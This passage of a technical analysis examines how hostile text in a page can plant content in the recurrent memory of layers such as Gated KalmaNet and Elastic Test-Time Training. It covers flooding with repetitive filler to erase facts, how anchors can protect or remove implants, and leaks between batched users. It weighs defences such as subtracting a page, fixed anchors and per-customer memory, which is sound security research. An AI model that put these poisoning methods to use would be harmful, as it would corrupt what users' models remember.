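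| Flood tokens | Gated DeltaNet, one token repeated | Gated DeltaNet, varied text | Gated KalmaNet, one token repeated | Gated KalmaNet, varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 28% | 57% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 14.1% | 9% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 5% |

The penalty λ causes the loss under repetition. It scales with H, and 500 copies of one token raise it to about 10. An old fact stated once has a weight of 1, so the memory returns 1/(1 + 10) of it, even though the repeated key is almost unrelated to the fact. Varied text raises λ more slowly because it spreads over all 128 directions, but it also competes with the fact in the fact's own direction. In both cases, once the flood is long, doubling its length roughly halves what is left of the fact. In Gated DeltaNet, the loss from varied text compounds, so very little is left after 2,000 tokens.

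Peng and colleagues encountered the problem of repetitive text on a harmless benchmark. One recall task hides a fact that occurs once in filler where 19 of every 20 words can occur over 10,000 times. They blame the regression for giving the filler too much weight. Gated KalmaNet was competitive on the other ten recall tasks. An attacker would only have to paste similar filler into a page to create the same conditions.

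In Gated KalmaNet, a token with w = 0 leaves the memory's answer unchanged, because the retention shrinks U, H and λ by the same factor. After 500 such tokens at r = 0.99, Gated DeltaNet keeps 0.7% of an implant. Gated KalmaNet keeps all of it, but with so little weight that one new statement under the same key outweighs it about 150 to 1. But one new write under an unrelated key would leave a third of the implant's answer in place, even after a single token with r = 0.01.

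This also changes what an operator should log. In the designs that decay to zero, a low product of retentions means an implant is largely gone from M. Here it means only that the next relevant write will override the implant.

### Taking one page back out

Because U and H are plain weighted sums, an operator could delete one page and keep the text on either side of it. The software would save U and H before and after the page, work out what the page added, multiply that by the retention factors applied since, and subtract it. The deletion would be exact only within one layer, since the page may have altered the keys and values that higher layers computed for later tokens. Restoring a saved copy of the memory would also discard everything the user wrote after the copy was made. Delta-rule layers don't allow this subtraction, because each later write depends on what the memory held at the time.

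The sums H and U have to change together. If the software restored H after the nine hostile writes in the example but left U unchanged, the memory would return 0.98 instead of 0.49.

### What the averaging is worth on ordinary text

Peng and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters and averaged their scores on ten short tests. Gated KalmaNet scored 58.89, Gated DeltaNet 57.00 and a Transformer 63.92. On questions about retrieved passages and long documents, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Gated KalmaNet scored at least 10% higher, in relative terms, than the other recurrent layers. The version that gives every past token equal weight dilutes a single late hostile write most, but it lowered the short-test average to 50.45. Developers are unlikely to accept that loss, so deployed versions will have some recency bias that an attacker can use.

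Larger models exist only as hybrids of attention and recurrent layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted Transformers by replacing half of their attention layers with recurrent ones. They compared three kinds of recurrent layer in 8-billion-parameter models on how well the models found facts hidden in long text.

| Recurrent layer | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens, one pass | 256,000 tokens, two chunks merged |
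|---|---|---|---|
| Gated KalmaNet | 91.5 | 32.9 | 70.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 85.8 | 30.1 | 66.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 74.7 | 22.9 | 62.0 |

The attention layers contribute to all of these scores, so the scores don't show how long the recurrent memory alone would hold a fact or an implant.

The last column comes from a method that processes each 128,000-token chunk separately and then averages the recurrent states. It also rescales the positions used by the attention layers. A hostile page in one chunk can't lower the retention of content in the other. But averaging gives both chunks equal weight, so a correction in the later chunk no longer benefits from being recent. In Gated KalmaNet, a flood of repetitive text in either chunk would still raise λ for the merged memory.

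### Pulling the memory back to an anchor

Ma and colleagues built Elastic Test-Time Training for a model that reconstructs moving 3D scenes from images taken at known camera positions. Its memory is a small network, which each layer updates once per chunk of input. Unrestrained updates let the weights drift, and the model overfitted. Their rule adds a step after each write:

M_new = M′ − s F ⊙ (M′ − A)

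M′ is the memory just after the write, and A is the anchor, a second full set of weights. F is an estimate of how important each weight is, s is a constant equal to 0.5, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each weight therefore moves a fraction p = s F of the way back to its anchor value.

If A were zero, this would be ordinary decay. Suppose training left a starting memory that returns 2 for some key, and a hostile page pushes the answer to 5. Thirty steps of 10% decay reduce the answer to 0.21, which removes both the hostile change and the trained default. If each step instead moves the memory 10% of the way back to its starting state, the answer is 2.13. A flood of text that forces strong forgetting would then return the memory to a state the developer chose. The user's facts would still fade, because they are also departures from the anchor.

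All this requires an anchor that hostile text can't move. Ma and colleagues compare three policies: keep the anchor at the starting weights, reset it to the current memory at every chunk, or make it a running average that moves halfway to the current memory after each chunk. In the table, a hostile chunk changes a weight by 1, later chunks write to other weights, and p stays at 0.1. The last column gives the image quality they measured, as PSNR in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match to the real picture.

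| Anchor | Implant after the hostile chunk | After 10 more chunks | After 30 more chunks | PSNR on test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No elastic step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26.9 |
| Reset at every chunk | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 27.0 |
| Running average | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 29.9 |
| Fixed at the start | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 28.3 |

The running-average anchor works best on images, but it would protect an implant. One chunk after the attack, the anchor has absorbed half of the hostile change, and the anchor and the weight soon meet at 82% of that change. From then on, whenever the user's text moves the weight, the elastic step pulls it back to the attacker's value. A fixed anchor avoids this. It scores 1.6 decibels lower than the running average, but still 1.4 decibels higher than the model without an elastic step. An operator could also move the anchor only after trusted chunks, though nobody has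 trained a model that way.

The table makes the fixed anchor look more effective than it is, because p changes over time in the actual rule. F is a running average of how much recent chunks changed each weight, and it halves with every chunk that doesn't change the weight. In the simplest of the paper's three estimates, with F starting at zero, a hostile change of size 1 loses 42% and then stops shrinking, while a change of 0.1 loses only 5%. Small, scattered hostile writes would therefore persist even with a trusted anchor, and the pull would act mainly on large changes. These figures leave out the normalization that the model also applies to its weights.

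Attacks on image classifiers that adapt while in use give some idea of how a moving reference behaves. Many of these classifiers keep a running average of their layers' activation statistics, starting from the values seen in training. *MedBN* (2024) reports that giving more weight to current inputs helps the classifier adapt but makes it less robust to malicious samples, the same trade-off as with the anchor. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that accuracy fell as poisoned samples accumulated and returned to normal once ordinary samples followed. This recovery is encouraging for general damage but is little evidence about an implant, which need not lower average accuracy.

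### One batch, one memory

Elastic Test-Time Training can also let one user's input affect another's results, through a sharing step that the other designs don't need. When the model processes several inputs in one batch, it averages their updates and applies the result to a single shared memory. A hostile input in a batch of 16 would therefore write into the memory used for the other 15, at a sixteenth of its strength. Sharing made no visible difference on benign scenes, where PSNR was 29.93 for batches of 16 and 29.92 for single inputs, but Ma and colleagues still ran their later experiments one input at a time. Anyone who serves such a model to several customers should do the same or keep a separate memory for each customer.

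Ma and colleagues have little evidence on long inputs. They compared anchors on four chunks of 2,048 tokens and say they did not train a model at the scale the method was meant for. Adding chunks after training also failed, with a model trained on one chunk scoring 22.0 when tested on four. The failures they describe include people shown in an old gesture after they have moved, as would happen if the memory held on to stale content. Nobody has published results for the elastic step on text, so its effect on how long a planted sentence persists is untested.
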